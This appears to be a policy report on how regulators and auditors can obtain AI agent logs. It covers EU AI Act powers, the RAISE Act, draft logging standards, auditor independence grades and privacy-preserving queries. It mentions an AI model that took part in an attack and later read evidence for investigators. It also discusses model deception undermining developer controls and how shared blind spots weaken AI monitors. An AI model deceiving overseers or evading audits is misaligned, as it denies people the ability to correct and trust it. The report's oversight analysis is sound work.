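*Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*, on ai-act-law.eu, lets a competent authority that gives reasons obtain the logs a vendor controls. Operators must also cooperate with the authorities. *Article 74*, as published by the European Commission, gives authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and training data. They can see source code only if they need it to assess whether the system complies and other checks have proved insufficient.

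The authority responsible for an agent depends on who built it. The European Union's amending regulation puts the AI Office, part of the European Commission, in charge when the same company or group makes both the agent and its model. This would cover ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. National authorities remain responsible for agents built on another company's model, such as HubSpot's Breeze, and for agents in some fields, including critical infrastructure. They also supervise most operators. If an employer used a hiring agent that OpenAI had built on its own model, the AI Office could demand OpenAI's records, and a national authority could demand the employer's.

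The AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and appoint independent auditors. It can also order a company to retain data, which would stop routine deletion but couldn't recover logs already deleted. A company that resists an inspection ordered by formal decision faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. These powers are much stronger than METR's were at OpenAI, but the AI Office can use them only to enforce duties that have already taken effect.

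None of these articles gives a researcher, a journalist or the recipient of a misdirected email a right to read the logs. They can complain to an authority, which may investigate. The AI Office must publish its decisions on non-compliance, including the company's name and any penalty, but must take account of the company's interest in confidentiality, so the public may not see the evidence behind a decision.

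### State laws in the United States

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the law doesn't cover companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them. The law therefore excludes most operators of AI agents, who hold the fullest records of what their agents do.

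Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, the report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. IRMI's list doesn't include session logs.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, incidents include loss of control that causes death or injury, and model deception that, outside an evaluation, undermines the developer's controls and increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack began inside an evaluation and caused no reported injuries, so it might not have qualified even if the law had been in force. An email that discloses one customer's account details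 clearly wouldn't qualify.

Earlier drafts of the law required a third-party audit. The final version dropped this requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Large developers must instead state the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California's law, SB 53, requires identical transparency reports. A developer could apparently comply by stating that no third party took part. None of these requirements gives a third-party auditor access to usage logs.

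### What the draft standards would record

Technical standards could fill in the details that Article 12 leaves open. Zhao and colleagues examined several drafts as they stood in September 2026. AI 300-1, from the US standards agency NIST, covers documenting datasets and models and leaves complete systems to future work. A company could follow it fully without documenting which tools its agent has or whether the approval step is on.

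The IETF's draft on agent identity is closer to what an auditor needs because it covers records of individual actions. It sets seven minimum fields for an audit record and requires the records to be tamper-evident. The fields include the action the agent requested but not its arguments, so a record could meet the minimum by showing that an agent asked to send an email without showing the recipient.

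OWASP, the software security non-profit, does ask for these arguments in its guidance on agents, and an operator can add them while following the IETF draft. But conforming to the draft doesn't by itself guarantee that a product's logs show where emails went. An Internet-Draft also creates no legal duty, and the IETF may still change it.

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard in preparation, covers event logging by AI systems in general, so its subject is the closest of the three to that of Article 12. Zhao and colleagues report that the drafts they could read do not specify which records would be needed to decide whether a particular claim is true. An auditor would still have to choose those records in advance, along with the policy, the period and the decision rule.

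### Assurance levels for voluntary audits

Companies can also agree to more scrutiny than the law requires. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that private auditors use confidential information to verify the safety and security claims of leading AI developers. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

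| Level | Access and trust | What the audit can show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Best current practice, proposed as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
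| AAL-3 | Takes fewer of the company's statements on trust | Risks across the company, with more confidence than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to detect deliberate deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Only an audit at the highest assurance level rules out serious deception by the company. At AAL-2, a company could still remove a damaging transcript before handing over the rest, and the auditor might not notice. A buyer should read "AAL-2" on a report as a measure of the audit's depth, not as a safety grade.

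Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the developer's whole company, including AI systems it uses only internally. But even a perfect audit of a developer wouldn't show how each customer has set up its agent.

Audit results go out of date quickly because companies keep changing their models and harnesses. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each conclusion state the assumptions it depends on and expire when one of them no longer holds. For example, a finding that an agent can't email outsiders should expire when the operator gives it a web browser.

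### Who appoints and pays the auditor

When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard terms so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for research into other ways to pay auditors, and for a non-profit body to oversee them, like the one that supervises the auditors of US public companies.

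In one situation, the amended AI Act prevents the vendor from choosing the assessor it pays. When the AI Office is responsible for a high-risk system that needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body, and the vendor pays that body directly. The notified body has much less incentive to be lenient because its future work depends on the Commission rather than the vendor.

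*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects. The table covers two of them.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the evidence can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited team reviews itself | Nothing, because it is the agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team with the same management | Changes by the agent, but not by the company that holds the log |
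| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | Later changes, because an outsider holds a way to detect them |
| 3 | Another party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access | Fabrication at the time of recording, because protected hardware produced the record |

The remaining grade measures how much technology an AI auditor shares with the agent it examines. Two systems built on the same model may miss the same faults. If each misses a share *p* of faults and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

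*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If an auditor and an existing check each miss 20% of faults, and their misses are independent, 4% of faults escape both. At a correlation of 0.5, 12% escape, and at a correlation of 1, 20% escape and the auditor adds nothing. Adding more auditors built on the same model helps little. By Ghanem and Al-Bander's formula, *n* auditors are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of auditors is equivalent to more than two.

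They also calculate that a conventional internal audit, with a human team, a second agent and the provider's logs, would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure illustrates how shared weaknesses could undermine an audit, but it isn't a measurement of real audits. It depends on assumed values, including that 90% of failures are common to the agent and an auditor from the same model family.

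An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. This rule prevents a company from offsetting weak evidence with a prestigious auditor, but it can also hide differences between audits. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading for the outside investigators at OpenAI. Findings that rested on its reading alone would probably get 0 for shared technology, and so 0 overall, the same as a self-review. Yet the investigation revealed far more than OpenAI's first account. Readers therefore need all three grades, which Ghanem and Al-Bander say an audit should report.

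They keep coverage separate from the grades. In one set of web measurements they discuss, 74 records stopped exactly at the collection tool's size limit. A signature could prove that nobody had altered such a record even if it contained only the beginning of the page. They therefore ask auditors to state whether each important observation ran to completion, which population it came from, and what it left out.

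### Giving access without exposing everything

Besides private information and passwords, logs can contain working methods of attack and trade secrets, such as the instructions that make an agent work well. A confidentiality agreement protects trade secrets best, because the harm comes from passing them on. It protects users less well, because a patient loses some privacy when an auditor reads their medical record, even if the auditor never mentions it.

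**On-site reading** keeps the records on the company's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Auditors who can read whole sessions can follow up on anything unexpected, which is useful when nobody knows in advance what went wrong. But reading whole sessions takes a lot of time, and readers of the final report can't check the evidence themselves.

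**Aggregate queries** let the auditor ask questions without reading any sessions. The auditor might ask how many emails with attachments an agent sent in March and how many had a matching approval. The company runs the query and returns two numbers. This suits questions about rates, but totals can still reveal what one customer's agent did. If there were 412 unapproved emails across all customers and 409 without one firm, that firm's agent sent three. The company could add a small random error to each answer to make this harder to work out. An error of about five would hardly matter in a count of 10,000 but would make a count of three useless, so this protection is least suited to questions about rare harms.

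The auditor must also trust the company to run the query on all of its logs. The auditor could check this by creating test violations through an ordinary customer account, without telling the company which ones they are, and seeing whether the count includes them. Brundage and colleagues also mention having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. A summary gives more detail than a count, but it may contain mistakes that the auditor can't detect without the original.

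**Storing records with a third party** protects them against deletion and later changes. The operator sends each record to an independent custodian as the agent works, and the custodian releases it only under conditions set in advance, such as an order from a regulator. The custodian can't supply records of actions that the harness never recorded. A store of many companies' logs would also attract hackers. Encryption reduces this risk if the custodian doesn't hold the key. Storing only hashes with the custodian would reduce it further, but the operator could then delete the original text.

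An auditor could combine these arrangements to check a claim about a month of emails. The auditor would use counts to find deliveries without a matching approval, read only those sessions on site, and compare them with the custodian's hashes. Most customers' messages would stay private, and the company couldn't rewrite those sessions without being caught.
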